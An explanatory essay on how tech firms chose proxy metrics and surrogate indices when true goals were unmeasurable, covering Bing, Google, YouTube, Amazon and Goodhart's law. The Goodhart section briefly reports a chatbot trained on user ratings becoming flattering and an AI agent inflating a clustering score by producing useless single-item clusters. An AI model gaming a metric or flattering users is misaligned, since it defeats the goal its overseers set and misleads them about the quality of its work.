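# How tech firms optimised products when the true objective could not be measured, and what carries over to AI

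## Metrics, experiments and goals that cannot be measured

Companies that run search engines, social networks and streaming services change their products constantly, and they decide which changes to keep largely by experiment. They show a new version to some users and the current one to others, then compare logged measurements of what the two groups do. This works well when the metric is what the company wants to improve, but it seldom is. A search company wants to be useful to people for years to come, and its logs don't measure that. Engineers therefore rely on things they can count, such as clicks, queries, visits and revenue, which sometimes favour the wrong version.

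*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which a bug caused Bing, Microsoft's search engine, to show one group of users very poor results. In that group, distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives had set query share (Bing's fraction of all searches) and revenue per search as two of their main long-term goals, so the bug looked like a success by those measures.

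When search results are bad, people who don't find an answer reword the query and try again, so the same task produces more queries. They also click on more advertisements, because the ads look better next to bad results. Kohavi and colleagues compare the effect to a shop raising its prices, which increases revenue at first, until customers gradually leave for a competitor.

Their repair began with arithmetic. Bing's monthly query count is a product of three terms:

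monthly queries = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose 1,000 users each have 10 sessions a month and type 2 queries per session, for 20,000 queries. If a bug raises queries per session to 2.4, the total rises to 24,000. If those users then lose patience and have only 8 sessions a month, the total drops to 19,200, below the original 20,000. The total combines a rise in queries per session with a fall in sessions per user, and only the fall is a reliable sign of trouble. More queries per session may mean that people are struggling, while fewer may mean that they found the answer quickly or that they gave up. The number of users can't be used to judge an experiment, because the experimenters decide how many people go into each group. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its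 criterion for judging changes, reasoning that satisfied people come back. The team would have preferred to count tasks per user but had no good way to tell where one task ended and the next began.

Song, Shi and Fu (2013) tested that reasoning directly in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*. For 47 days in early 2011, they gave half of 2.2 million users of a large commercial search engine an older, deliberately inferior ranking. Queries per session rose at once, to 3.66 against 3.57 on the first day. Sessions per user also rose for three days before starting to fall, and the fall was not statistically significant until almost two weeks had passed. A team that stopped the experiment after three days would have seen mildly encouraging results for a ranking known to be worse.

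The damage was larger among people who saw the bad results. Song and colleagues selected about 5,000 users in each group who first typed one of the worst-affected queries after the third week. In the degraded group, these users' daily sessions soon dropped by about 5%, and by as much as 20% at the peak. The share of their queries that just named a site they wanted to reach, such as "facebook", rose from around 40% to as much as 64% on one day. They had kept the search engine for easy searches, a change that would not be visible in a count of sessions alone.

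Sessions per user points in the right direction, unlike the metric it replaced at Bing, which moved easily but misled. Another drawback, however, is that it hardly moves. In his slides for *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* (2014), Kohavi put the typical effect of a Bing experiment on sessions per user close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.25%. An apparent gain of 2% would be eight standard deviations away, and he advised colleagues who saw one to look for a bug.

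### The basic terms

In an A/B test, the kind of experiment Bing ran, the company randomly assigns each user to the current product (the control) or a changed one (the treatment) and keeps them in that group throughout. Random assignment matters because ordinary usage data can mislead. Kohavi, Tang and Xu's textbook chapter *Introduction and Motivation* gives the example of Microsoft's Office 365, where subscribers who see more crashes cancel less often. The crashes don't make them stay; heavy users see more crashes and are also the least likely to cancel.

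The treatment effect is the difference that a change itself makes to a metric. When groups are assigned at random, the difference between their averages estimates this effect. In the degraded-ranking experiment, the first-day effect on queries per session was 3.66 − 3.57 = 0.09, or about 2.5%.

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that cannot be measured, or cannot be measured in time. Bing used queries per user as a proxy for success in the market, and the bug showed that it was a bad one. Statisticians call a proxy a surrogate when it is an early outcome that analysts use to estimate a later one.

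The overall evaluation criterion, or OEC, is the metric or weighted set of metrics that a company agrees in advance to use to decide which version is better. Kohavi, Tang and Xu say it should respond within a week or two, be sensitive enough to show differences, and predict long-term goals. Profit is a poor predictor of long-term goals because a company can increase it this month by raising prices. The company has to choose the criterion in advance because chance alone pushes about one metric in twenty past the usual threshold of significance, so a team that chooses afterwards can often find a metric that appears to have improved.

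A guardrail metric is one that a change need not improve but must not worsen beyond a set limit. *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* describes a test of extra links inside advertisements, which were supposed to raise revenue per user without harming key measures of engagement. Revenue rose, but the user metrics got worse, probably because the links took up space. Engineers compensated by cutting the average number of ads per query, and the revised version earned tens of millions of dollars more a year with no measurable harm to users. A revenue figure is hard to interpret without such a limit. Kohavi, Tang and Xu recount that in 2012 a longer headline format for ads raised Bing's revenue by 12%, enough to trigger an automatic alarm for suspiciously good results. The gain was real, and the user metrics had not significantly declined.

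A holdout is a random group of users from whom a company withholds a change, or a whole set of changes, for months or years. A firm that ships fifty improvements in a quarter might keep 1% of its users on the old version until the following year. Comparing these users with everyone else lets the firm measure slow effects and the combined effect of all fifty changes, which a two-week test cannot do.

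### Why a goal escapes measurement

Some goals take too long to measure. Bing would like to know what each user will be worth over a lifetime, but it runs more than 10,000 experiments a year and cannot wait years for each result. Kohavi and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a better experience will eventually bring in more users per month, and that their experiments cannot test this assumption.

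Other goals cannot be measured from logs, however long the company waits. Craswell and Radlinski, two Bing researchers writing on the company's blog, asked readers to imagine two pages with the same information, one of them cluttered with ads and pop-up windows. A person sent to the cluttered page may still find the answer and leave the same record of a successful click. Bing pays trained judges to catch such differences, but the judges cannot know whether someone who typed "florida songs" wanted songs about Florida or songs by the rapper Flo Rida. Only the searcher knows, and a questionnaire after every search would spoil the experience it was meant to measure. Craswell and Radlinski concluded that Bing needed both click records and judges' ratings.

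A third difficulty is that a change can affect the control group or people outside the experiment. *Measuring Service Level Learning Effects in Search via Query Randomized Experiments* (Musgrave, Han and Gupta, 2023) describes one way this happens. Many search systems rank items partly by how often earlier users clicked on them. If a new ranking leads the treatment group to click on different items, those clicks change the rankings that the control group also sees. Comparing the groups then misses whatever part of the effect they share. It also misses effects on people who never use the product and so are in neither group, such as the owner of a website that a search engine demotes.

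Finally, people may disagree about what the goal is, which better data cannot resolve. Google's managers had such an argument in February 2019, in an email thread of Ben Gomes, then head of search, titled *Getting ridiculous*. It became public as an antitrust exhibit in 2023. The company had drafted a target of 2% growth in commercial queries for the year. Shashi Thakur, who worked on search, objected that his team was trying to make searches more efficient, which could reduce queries in the short term. He compared search to a shopping mall, where each shop visited is a user's task, each product looked at is a query, and each purchase is a click on an ad. The search team wanted people to get in and out of the shops quickly and come back to the mall often, even if they looked at fewer products on each trip. Nick Fox, another manager, thought the finance and advertising staff had a different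 goal. He wrote that the advertising team's objective was clearly revenue, whereas search's objective "isn't revenue (or even queries)". Gomes worried that his people were "getting too close to the money".

According to The Star's *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads* (2023), a Bloomberg report of the trial, Gomes drafted a reply to the head of advertising pointing out that his team could easily increase the number of queries in ways that hurt users, for instance by turning off spelling correction. He testified that they would never have done so. The episode ended with the two men agreeing to stop using queries as a metric and to count groups of queries instead, which is close to counting tasks, as Bing's engineers had wanted to do.

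### Company value and user welfare

Kohavi and colleagues recommend customer lifetime value, roughly the revenue a customer will bring in over the whole relationship, as the guide for choosing an overall evaluation criterion (OEC). This is better than chasing this week's revenue, but it still measures the company's money and reflects harm to users only to the extent that harmed users leave or spend less. It differs from user welfare, which is how well off people are because of the product, by their own considered judgement or by measures of well-being. Lifetime value and user welfare can move together where people can easily tell that a service has got worse and can switch to an alternative.

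The American antitrust case against Google included a dispute over how far search quality and revenue can diverge. The *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) of the US District Court for the District of Columbia describes a 2020 experiment in which Google degraded parts of its ranking for about three months. Google's internal quality score fell by one point, about twice the drop the company would expect from removing Wikipedia from its index. Global search revenue fell by only 0.66% to 0.99%. The court concluded that Google could make search significantly worse without losing significant revenue. *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*, by Jenner & Block, lists the study among the evidence for monopoly power. Pandu Nayak of Google had testified that a much larger drop in quality might cause a disproportionately larger loss of traffic.

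Ryan Moulton, a Google ranking engineer who said he had set up the experiments, rejected the court's reading in posts that Search Engine Roundtable collected in May 2025. He wrote that the numbers were big, not small. He has a point about scale, because a fall of that size would be roughly $1.0 to $1.4 billion a year on the $146 billion of advertising revenue that the court gives for 2021. He also argued that the ratio of quality to growth understates the true link because it compares two very noisy quantities, and that people with worse results attempt fewer tasks. The degraded-ranking experiment of 2011 supports the last claim.

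But even if Moulton is right about everything, the revenue figure measures what Google lost, not what its users lost in wasted time or wrong answers. Even a perfect forecast of Google's revenue ten years out would not measure that. Sessions per user does not measure users' welfare directly either. It is a reasonable proxy in search, where most people want to finish a task quickly and leave. On a video service or a social network, someone may return every evening out of a habit they would rather not have, and that would also raise the metric.

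### Goodhart's law

The general form of the problem carries the name of the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people lean on it for control. Most people know the later wording that Marilyn Strathern popularised: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms:

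- Regressional: choosing the highest score also selects for luck and error, so the winner is usually worse than its score.
- Extremal: a link that held over the ordinary range breaks down at values nobody had observed before.
- Causal: the company raises the metric by a route that bypasses the goal, as Bing's bug did with queries.
- Adversarial: other people with aims of their own learn what the metric rewards and game it.

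The harm from the regressional kind depends on how the errors are distributed. Write the metric as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is an independent error. If both follow normal distributions with mean zero and equal spread, the expected value of G given M is half of M, however large M becomes. Raising the metric then still improves the goal, on average by half as much. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when very large errors are more common than very large values of the goal, the relationship can turn negative among the top scores, so that a higher score means a worse result. A company that has only tested its metric on ordinary changes has little way of knowing which of these situations it is in.

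The same problem arises when a machine optimises a metric. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o chatbot model after training based partly on users' ratings had made the model flatter them. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent that was assigned to improve a system for sorting items into a hierarchy of clusters, using a score for how coherent the clusters were. The agent raised the score by making more and smaller clusters, until the deepest levels held single items and the hierarchy was useless. The engineers capped the number of levels and added a measure of usability. In 15 runs and more than 150 iterations, the agent never met all three of their criteria at once.

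## Choosing a metric that stands for the goal

### From a goal in words to a number

A team that has not agreed on what its product is for will have trouble agreeing on how to measure it. *Measuring the User Experience on a Large Scale* (Rodden, Hutchinson and Fu, 2010) describes a procedure used on more than 20 products and projects at Google. The team first writes down its goal in words, without yet considering whether it can be measured. It then lists signals, which are things people would do or feel if the product were meeting the goal or failing to. Failure is sometimes easier to spot, because a person who abandons a task or presses "undo" leaves a clear trace. Finally, the team turns the signals into metrics, usually percentages or averages per user, since raw counts go up whenever the product gains users.

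Gmail is one of their examples. Firms often count everyone who opens a product at least once in seven days, but that count could rise even if every user left each week, provided enough new ones arrived. The Gmail team reasoned that engaged users check their email as part of their daily routine, so it chose the share of active users who visited on five or more days in the past week. It found that this measure strongly predicted whether people would still be using Gmail later. That check is useful, but it only compares one kind of usage with another, so someone whose employer runs on Gmail will do well on both even if they dislike it.

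The procedure leaves a team with several candidate metrics. The team still has to test them and then combine the best into an overall evaluation criterion (OEC).

### Direction and sensitivity

In *Online Evaluation for Effective Web Service Development*, a 2018 tutorial from the Russian search company Yandex, Budylin, Drutsa and colleagues ask for two properties in a metric. The first is direction, which means that when a product change moves the metric, the sign of the movement should show whether the change helped or hurt users. The second is sensitivity, the ability to detect a real effect, in practice within the week or two that a test lasts.

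A rise in page views doesn't reliably show that a product has improved. People may like a feature, or, as Rodden and colleagues point out, they may be lost in a confusing one and clicking around to get out.

Sensitivity is a matter of arithmetic. To have the customary 80% chance of detecting a difference δ in a metric with variance σ², a test needs roughly this many users in each group:

n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

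Kohavi (2023), in *A/B Tests*, gives the example of a website where 5% of visitors buy something and the owners want to detect a rise to 5.25%. The variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 and the rise, δ, is 0.0025, so each group needs about 121,600 people. Detecting a rise a fifth as large takes 25 times as many, or about three million per group.

A firm that cannot find three million more users can try to reduce the metric's variance instead. *Measuring Metrics* (Dmitriev and Wu, 2016) reports that capping revenue at $10 per user let Bing detect changes 30% smaller with the same number of users, because a few big spenders no longer dominated the metric. It also helps to replace a count that has no upper limit, such as the number of queries per user that lead to a click, with the share of queries that do, which is always between 0 and 1.

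However, a more sensitive ratio can be a less reliable guide to whether a change is good. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes a test on Microsoft's MSN home page in which the team moved a block of links from near the bottom to a higher position. The block's click rate fell by 40%, because clicks on it rose by 74% while the number of times people saw it rose by 200%. The team judged the change good because revenue increased and the click rate for the whole page stayed flat. It is just as easy to mistake a rise for an improvement. Kohavi criticises a conference talk whose speakers celebrated a 109% rise in clicks on a widget they had moved to the left of a page, without showing what happened to whatever had been there before.

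### How Bing graded its metrics

The Bing ranking bug had shown that intuitions about which way a metric should move are unreliable, so Bing's engineers built a system for checking them. They took past experiments whose effect on users they had already agreed on, recomputed each candidate metric for every experiment, and counted how often the metric matched the agreed effect.

The collection held more than 100 experiments. Some were typical of different parts of the search engine, some had tested changes purely to learn how people behave, and some contained bugs known to have hurt users. The engineers particularly wanted cases in which their current metrics failed. One metric, for instance, counts a query as successful if the searcher clicks a result and stays on that page for more than 30 seconds. Someone who types "time in Rome" and reads the answer at the top of the results page clicks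 nothing, so the search counts as a failure. A change that adds more such answers therefore lowers the metric even though it helps people.

To label each experiment as good or bad for users, Bing had a panel of analysts review it with the person who had run it, looking at user studies, feedback and any other evidence they had. Bing could not use its launch decisions as labels, because it launched many infrastructure changes that users never noticed and held back early versions of good ideas. The analysts took care not to decide on the existing metrics alone, because that would have biased the results towards the metrics they were hoping to replace. Dmitriev and Wu call the process slow and expensive.

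They scored sensitivity as the average size of a metric's t-statistic (the treatment effect divided by its standard error) across the collection, or more simply as the share of experiments in which the effect was statistically significant. For agreement with the panel, let A be the number of experiments in which the metric moved significantly in the same direction as the verdict, D the number in which it moved significantly the other way, and N the total. Then

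agreement = (w₁ × max(A, D) − w₂ × min(A, D)) / N

where the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. Taking the larger of A and D allows for metrics such as loading time, where lower is better.

In practice Bing mostly used max(A, D) / N, which ignores a metric's errors, on the grounds that errors usually had known causes and the analyst would notice them from other metrics. Ignoring errors can change which metric scores highest. Suppose that in 100 experiments one metric is right 40 times and wrong 20 times, while another is right 30 times and never wrong. The simplified formula scores the first higher, 0.40 to 0.30. Weighting right and wrong results equally puts the second ahead, 0.15 to 0.10. A team that plans to rely mostly on one metric should choose the second.

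Of the common metrics that Dmitriev and Wu compared, sessions per user agreed least with the panel's verdicts. This was because it seldom moved, not because it moved the wrong way. People's need to search is fairly constant, so a rise mostly has to come from rival search engines. Click rates agreed best, especially the click rate on ordinary web results. Bing had even better metrics based on its own more elaborate definition of success, which it kept secret. When the click rate on ads or the number of queries per user rose, the panel usually judged that users were worse off. Technical measures of the search engine's operation were sensitive but agreed poorly with the panel.

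Engineers also used the system to settle some practical arguments. Bing had measured effort by the time from a person's first query to their first click. When the engineers counted only clicks after which the person stayed away for at least 30 seconds, sensitivity rose by 84% and agreement tripled, with no more errors than before. Changing the 30 seconds to 15 or 60 in five success metrics made hardly any difference, so there was little reason to debate the threshold.

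### If the verdicts are wrong

All of this depends on the panel. Some of its errors will be roughly random, and those do limited damage. Suppose one metric is right in all 100 experiments and another is right in 80. If the panel mislabels 10 experiments at random, the first metric scores 90. The second scores about 74, because it loses credit for about 8 right answers and gains credit for about 2 wrong ones. The better metric still scores higher, though its lead shrinks from 20 points to about 16.

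Errors that the panel shares with a metric are much worse. Suppose the panel favours changes that increase clicks, and this bias causes all 10 of its wrong verdicts. A click metric that makes the same 10 mistakes will score 100, and the perfect metric will score 90. Adding more experiments labelled by the same people doesn't help, because the number of errors grows with the collection.

Dmitriev and Wu acknowledge that their choice of experiments was biased, and they advise analysts to repeat their tests on a random sample of recent ones. Those experiments have no verdicts, though, so they can confirm a metric's sensitivity but not its direction. The panel could also contain errors from the experiments themselves. Kohavi says that about 6% of Microsoft's experiments have untrustworthy results because the sizes of the groups differ by more than chance can explain, often because of automated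 traffic. Bing screened its random sample for this fault. Striking results from small tests are also poor evidence for a verdict. When Kohavi simulated tests with only a 10% chance of detecting a real improvement of 5%, the significant results overstated the improvement about fourfold on average, and 3.6% of them had the wrong sign.

The panel used the evidence available at the time to judge whether a change had given users a better experience with Bing, so no screening can rule out harm that appears later. A change whose harm takes a year to appear could go into the collection as a success, and the system would then favour metrics that score similar changes well.

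### A weighted sum, or one target with limits

No single metric covers everything a firm cares about. According to *Introduction and Motivation*, Bing's OEC weighs revenue against measures of user experience. Kohavi says it combines four metrics into one score, and a typical report includes another 2,000 to help engineers work out why the score moved. Instead of using a weighted sum, a firm can choose one target and set guardrail metrics around it. Dmitriev and colleagues explain that Microsoft usually includes page loading time as a guardrail. Because almost any new feature slows a page slightly, they tolerate small delays but generally refuse large ones.

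Amazon tried both methods on its marketing emails while Kohavi worked there. It first judged each campaign by the revenue from people who clicked through and bought something. Sending more email could only increase that figure, so customers got far too many emails. Amazon then limited each customer to one email every so many days, but a mediocre email today would block a better one tomorrow, and predicting later emails proved too complicated. Finally, the team estimated how much future revenue Amazon lost when someone unsubscribed, and subtracted those losses from each campaign's revenue. More than half the campaigns had a negative score. The team also changed the unsubscribe page so that, by default, people unsubscribed only from the type of email that had annoyed them.

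The subtraction worked because Amazon could estimate both quantities in dollars. But it counted only Amazon's loss, so it recorded no loss for an irritated customer who never got round to unsubscribing.

For many pairs of metrics the exchange rate is much less obvious. Take a change to a search engine that raises revenue by 2% and lowers sessions per user by 0.3%, and score it as

score = % change in revenue + w × % change in sessions per user

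| Weight w on sessions | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 − 0.3 = +1.7 | Launch |
| 5 | 2 − 1.5 = +0.5 | Launch |
| 10 | 2 − 3.0 = −1.0 | Reject |

The verdict changes at w = 2 / 0.3, or about 6.7. With seemingly neutral equal weights (w = 1), revenue would decide almost every case because sessions per user moves so little.

Choosing w = 5 commits the firm to accepting every change that raises revenue by more than 5% for each 1% of sessions lost. Ten changes like this one would raise revenue by about 22% and lower sessions per user by 3%. Twenty would raise revenue by about 49% and lower sessions per user by 6%. The formula doesn't account for sessions already lost, so a twenty-first change would pass as easily as the first.

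The meaning of the weight of 5 depends on the firm's goal. If the goal is long-run revenue, the weight is a forecast that losing 1% of sessions now will eventually cost about 5% of revenue, and data could show that forecast to be wrong. If the goal is to do right by users, someone has to decide how much of their benefit the firm will give up for revenue, and no experiment can settle that.

A large weight also magnifies noise. If the standard error on the sessions figure is 0.2 percentage points, the 95% interval for the true change runs from about −0.7% to +0.1%. With a weight of 5 on sessions, the interval for the score runs from −1.5 to +2.5, even if the revenue figure is exact. A firm that gives sessions a large weight therefore has to run bigger tests to tell whether a change improves the score.

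Limits avoid the need for an exchange rate, but a sharp cutoff can produce odd decisions. If the firm maximises revenue on condition that sessions per user fall by no more than 0.2%, it will reject the change above. It will also reject a change that raises revenue by 10% and reduces sessions by 0.21%, but accept one that raises revenue by 0.1% and reduces sessions by 0.19%. The rule ignores losses within the limit, even though ten losses of 0.19% add up to nearly 2%. Noise also makes it hard to tell whether a change is within the limit, so checking properly requires a statistical test designed for the purpose.

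A weighted sum seems the better choice where a firm can estimate how much one metric is worth in terms of another, as Amazon could. Where it can't, or where it doesn't want its teams to offset harm to users with gains on other metrics, a limit is safer, provided someone tracks the cumulative effect of their changes. Kohavi advises firms that don't yet know their weights to start with a few separate metrics and work out the weights over time.

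### YouTube's move from views to watch time

In 2011 YouTube used machine learning to recommend whatever videos would get the most clicks, and views soared. Cristos Goodrow, who ran search and recommendations, described what went wrong in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. Someone looking for footage of a fight would click on a picture of a punch and get a man in his living room talking about the fight. The viewer would give up and try one video after another, and YouTube counted each attempt as a success. Counting queries at Bing had much the same fault.

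On March 15, 2012, YouTube switched its recommendations to favour watch time. Views fell by about 20% in a day. Some video makers lost much of their advertising income, and one told Goodrow that he could no longer pay his mortgage. YouTube kept the change, and in October it began adjusting its search rankings the same way.

If views had still been the deciding metric, YouTube would have rejected this change after any test. It accepted the loss of views because its managers had returned to their stated goal, value to the viewer, and decided that views no longer stood for it. The early results were encouraging but limited as evidence. Watch time rose, but that was to be expected once the software was optimised to raise it. Goodrow also found that as many people were visiting as before, which is better evidence, though it shows only that the change had not driven people away.

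The switch also suited the business, because longer viewing left more room for ads. In a post to video makers that year, YouTube wrote that more watching was a sign of happier viewers. In an interview with WNYC Studios, Goodrow compared ranking by clicks to a camera shop recommending whichever model most people bought, and ranking by watch time to asking customers afterwards how much they liked the camera. But watch time is closer to recording how many hours they used it. Hours of use may reflect how much people like a camera, but they often don't for videos, as Goodrow's team came to accept. "Not all watchtime is equal," YouTube conceded in a later account of its recommendations, which gives the example of staying up late with random videos instead of learning a language. The company added viewer surveys to tell the difference.

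In the meantime YouTube had turned the metric into a target, setting a goal in 2013 of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016 (Dinzeo, *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial*, 2026). Lawyers for a young woman who blamed YouTube and Meta for her mental health problems questioned Goodrow about that goal in a Los Angeles court in February 2026. He answered that YouTube "is not designed to maximise time" and aims to give people the most value (The Star, *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction*, 2026). The jury found against the company, which appealed in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). Goodrow's answer may accurately describe the system YouTube runs today, which uses surveys, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2012 post, which told video makers that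 YouTube's suggestions now focused on videos that would increase the time people spent watching.

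## Testing whether a short-term metric predicts the long-term result

YouTube's managers replaced views with watch time because they believed it was closer to what viewers valued. A company with a few years of records can partly test such a belief by checking how well users' behaviour in their first weeks predicted whether they were still using the product later. Economists have built a formal method on this idea, the surrogate index, which estimates the long-term effect of a change from a short experiment.

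### How the surrogate index works

Suppose a streaming service wants to know how a change will affect retention after six months but can test it for only two weeks. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, describe a method with three steps:

1. Take older data on users whose six-month retention the company already knows, and fit a model that predicts it from their first two weeks. Suppose the model puts the chance of staying at 50%, plus 2 points for each weekly session.
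2. Run the new test for two weeks, then use the model to predict the chance of staying for every user in both groups.
3. Compare the average predictions. If the treatment group has 5.5 sessions a week and the control group has 5, the predictions are 61% and 60%, so the estimated effect is +1 point.

Most applications combine several short-term outcomes. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) gives the example of a cash grant to the parents of eight-year-olds. Researchers want to know whether the grant will help the children graduate from high school, but they have data only up to age ten. They can predict graduation from school enrolment, test scores and height at that age. The older data determine how much weight each measure gets, so nobody has to set it by judgement, as a team must when it combines revenue and sessions into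 an overall evaluation criterion.

In symbols, let W be 1 for users in the treatment group and 0 for those in the control group. Let S be their short-term outcomes, X what the company knew about them beforehand, and Y the long-term outcome. The surrogate index is the average Y in the older data among people with given values of S and X:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x, older data]

The estimated effect is the difference between the two groups' average index in the new test:

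estimated effect = E[μ(S, X) | W = 1] − E[μ(S, X) | W = 0]

This equals the true long-term effect under three assumptions, in which ⊥ means "is statistically independent of" and the vertical bar means "given":

- Random assignment: W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) | X in the new test. Y(1) is the long-term outcome a user would have with the change and Y(0) the outcome without it, and likewise for S. The two groups must not differ systematically before the test begins.
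- Surrogacy: W ⊥ Y | S, X in the new test. Once an analyst knows a user's short-term outcomes and background, knowing the user's group gives no further help in predicting the long-term outcome.
- Comparability: P ⊥ Y | S, X, where P records which dataset a person comes from. People with the same short-term outcomes and background must have the same long-term prospects in the older data and in the new test.

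Random assignment holds by design in an A/B test. Surrogacy fails if the change affects the long-term outcome in a way that the short-term outcomes don't capture, or if something unrecorded, such as free time, influences both the short-term and long-term outcomes.

Older data can also mislead about a new kind of change. Athey and colleagues imagine a company that has mostly run informative advertisements, so the people who clicked were usually interested in the product and often bought it. If the company then tests a clickbait ad, clicks will rise and the index will predict sales that don't happen. Adding time spent on the website as another surrogate would reduce the error. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes another error, which occurs when a company sends its best offers to people who were active early on. The model will attribute retention produced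 by the later offers to the early activity, so the index will overestimate the effect of anything that raises activity.

Researchers can't check surrogacy and comparability with only the data needed to build the index, because the older data don't show who received the treatment and the new test has no long-term outcomes yet. They therefore have to validate the method on cases where they already know the treatment's long-term effect.

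### Predicting nine years from six quarters

GAIN was a programme that helped welfare recipients in California find work. In the late 1980s, researchers randomly assigned people to the programme or to a control group, and they had data on both groups for the next 36 quarters. Athey and colleagues focused on Riverside county, where 4,405 people were in the programme and 1,040 in the control group. Over those nine years, GAIN raised the average employment rate there by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2.

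Athey and colleagues then put Riverside's long-term results aside and tried to predict them. They fitted a model to data on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, using employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first six quarters, and applied it to Riverside's first six quarters. The index came to 6.1 points, with a standard error of 0.6. They describe the standard error as 35% smaller than that of the full experiment, though the two figures they print suggest it was about half as large. Extending the effect seen in the first six quarters would have given a forecast of 11.7 points, nearly twice the true figure, because the programme's effect faded.

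That is a good result from a year and a half of data, but the test was easier than it looks. The nine-year average includes the six quarters used to build the index. Those quarters account for about 2 of the 6.4 points (11.7 × 6/36), so only the other 4.4 had to be forecast. It would also have been hard to know in advance that six quarters were enough. With only three, the index was 4.2 points, which is clearly too low, although the standard error of 0.4 makes it look precise.

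Athey and colleagues could also test the assumptions because they had the full data. Surrogacy passed at six quarters, since being in the programme made no significant further difference to employment once the early records were taken into account. Comparability failed, since people in Riverside worked significantly less than people elsewhere with the same early records and background. The estimate was close anyway, perhaps partly by luck. Without assuming surrogacy, they could conclude only that the effect lay between −18.6 and +12.4 points.

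A surrogate index has a small standard error because a prediction from early records leaves out most of the variation in the long-term result. Illness, family events and local layoffs, for example, all affect whether someone has a job over nine years. But the standard error covers only sampling error and is calculated as if surrogacy holds. *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (2026) gives an example from an HIV trial. The surrogate was patients' count of CD4 cells (the white blood cells that the virus attacks) at week 20, and the outcome was the count at week 96. Assuming surrogacy made the standard error much smaller, but it also changed the estimate a lot. The assumption was probably false, because patients with the same week-20 count and background still differed by about 37 cells at week 96 depending on their treatment.

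### The surrogate paradox

An index can also get the direction of an effect wrong. Suppose the streaming service tests a notification feature that adds 0.5 sessions a week. In its older data each extra weekly session predicts 2 more points of retention, so the index gives

0.5 × 2 = +1 point

The notifications also annoy people, however. Some of them open the app more often for a while and then cancel because they are tired of being interrupted. This costs 1.5 points of retention by a route that the session count misses, so the true effect is

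+1 − 1.5 = −0.5 points

The company would launch a feature that drives users away. Testing the feature on more people would not prevent this, because a larger sample would only make the company more certain of the +1.

A treatment can make the outcome worse even when it improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) treats it as the most serious risk of relying on surrogates in medicine, worse than approving a drug that does nothing.

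The best-known medical precedent is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Doctors knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, and that certain drugs suppressed those heartbeats, so they were already prescribing the drugs when CAST compared them with a placebo. Patients who took encainide or flecainide, two of the drugs, died more often than patients on the placebo, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial in 1989.

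The streaming service could try to measure the annoyance. Suppose 3% of the treatment group switch notifications off, and in the older data people who did this had retention 30 points lower than others with the same number of sessions. Adding this surrogate lowers the index by 0.9 points (3% of 30), to +0.1. That is much closer to the true effect but still has the wrong sign, because some annoyed people leave notifications on. Athey and colleagues recommend using several surrogates for this reason. Each one can capture an effect on retention that the others miss, although a team can only add surrogates that it has thought of and has older data on.

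Another response is to ask how badly surrogacy would have to fail before the decision changed. In the notification example, a hidden harm of more than 1 point would reverse it. A product manager can discuss whether that much harm is plausible without knowing the exact figure. *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach* (Fan, Manzanares and colleagues, 2026) develops a general version of this check. Surrogacy requires that, among people with the same surrogates and background, the treatment and the long-term outcome are unrelated. The method lets the analyst assume instead a relationship of a given form and strength, described by a copula (a function that captures how two variables move together, separately from how each is distributed). Each copula gives one corrected estimate of the long-term effect, and an analyst who doesn't want to choose one gets a range of possible effects.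 The paper applies the method to an anti-poverty programme in Pakistan and concludes that such checks are important.

### Nine trials in poor countries

GAIN is a single case, so Bernard and colleagues repeated the test on nine randomised trials in Latin America, South Asia and East Africa. The treatments included cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy, and the final outcomes were measured 5 to 20 years later. For each trial, they calculated the true long-term effect, then hid the long-term outcome and estimated the effect with a surrogate index. They fitted the prediction model to the trial's own control group, so the comparability assumption is about as safe as it can be.

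The index still underestimated the long-term effect on average with all ten estimators. The average true effect was 0.105 standard deviations of the outcome, and the index fell short by 0.05 to 0.07, so its estimates were roughly half the size they should have been. Bernard and colleagues think the main reason is that surveys missed some of the treatments' benefits, such as gains in social or emotional skills. The model's prediction errors may have added to the shortfall. But the index's standard errors were on average 52% of the size of those from the actual long-term data.

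They suggest that researchers could treat the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect, but a single estimate seems too unreliable to use that way. For the estimator they studied most closely, the average error was −0.05 with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so if the errors were normally distributed, nearly three in ten estimates would be too high. The trials also tested programmes meant to help people, where the effects that the index misses are mostly further benefits. A company testing notifications or extra ads has more reason to expect the unmeasured effects to be harmful.

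### Why past experiments are better evidence than past users

The simplest way to fit an index is to compare users. Those who visited more in their first two weeks were more likely to stay, so visits get a positive weight. But as with the crashes in Office 365, the link may not be causal. People with more free time may both visit more often and be more likely to stay. The 2 points per session could then come entirely from differences between the people who visit often and those who don't. If so, a feature that persuades everyone to open the app more often would not increase retention, even if it annoyed nobody.

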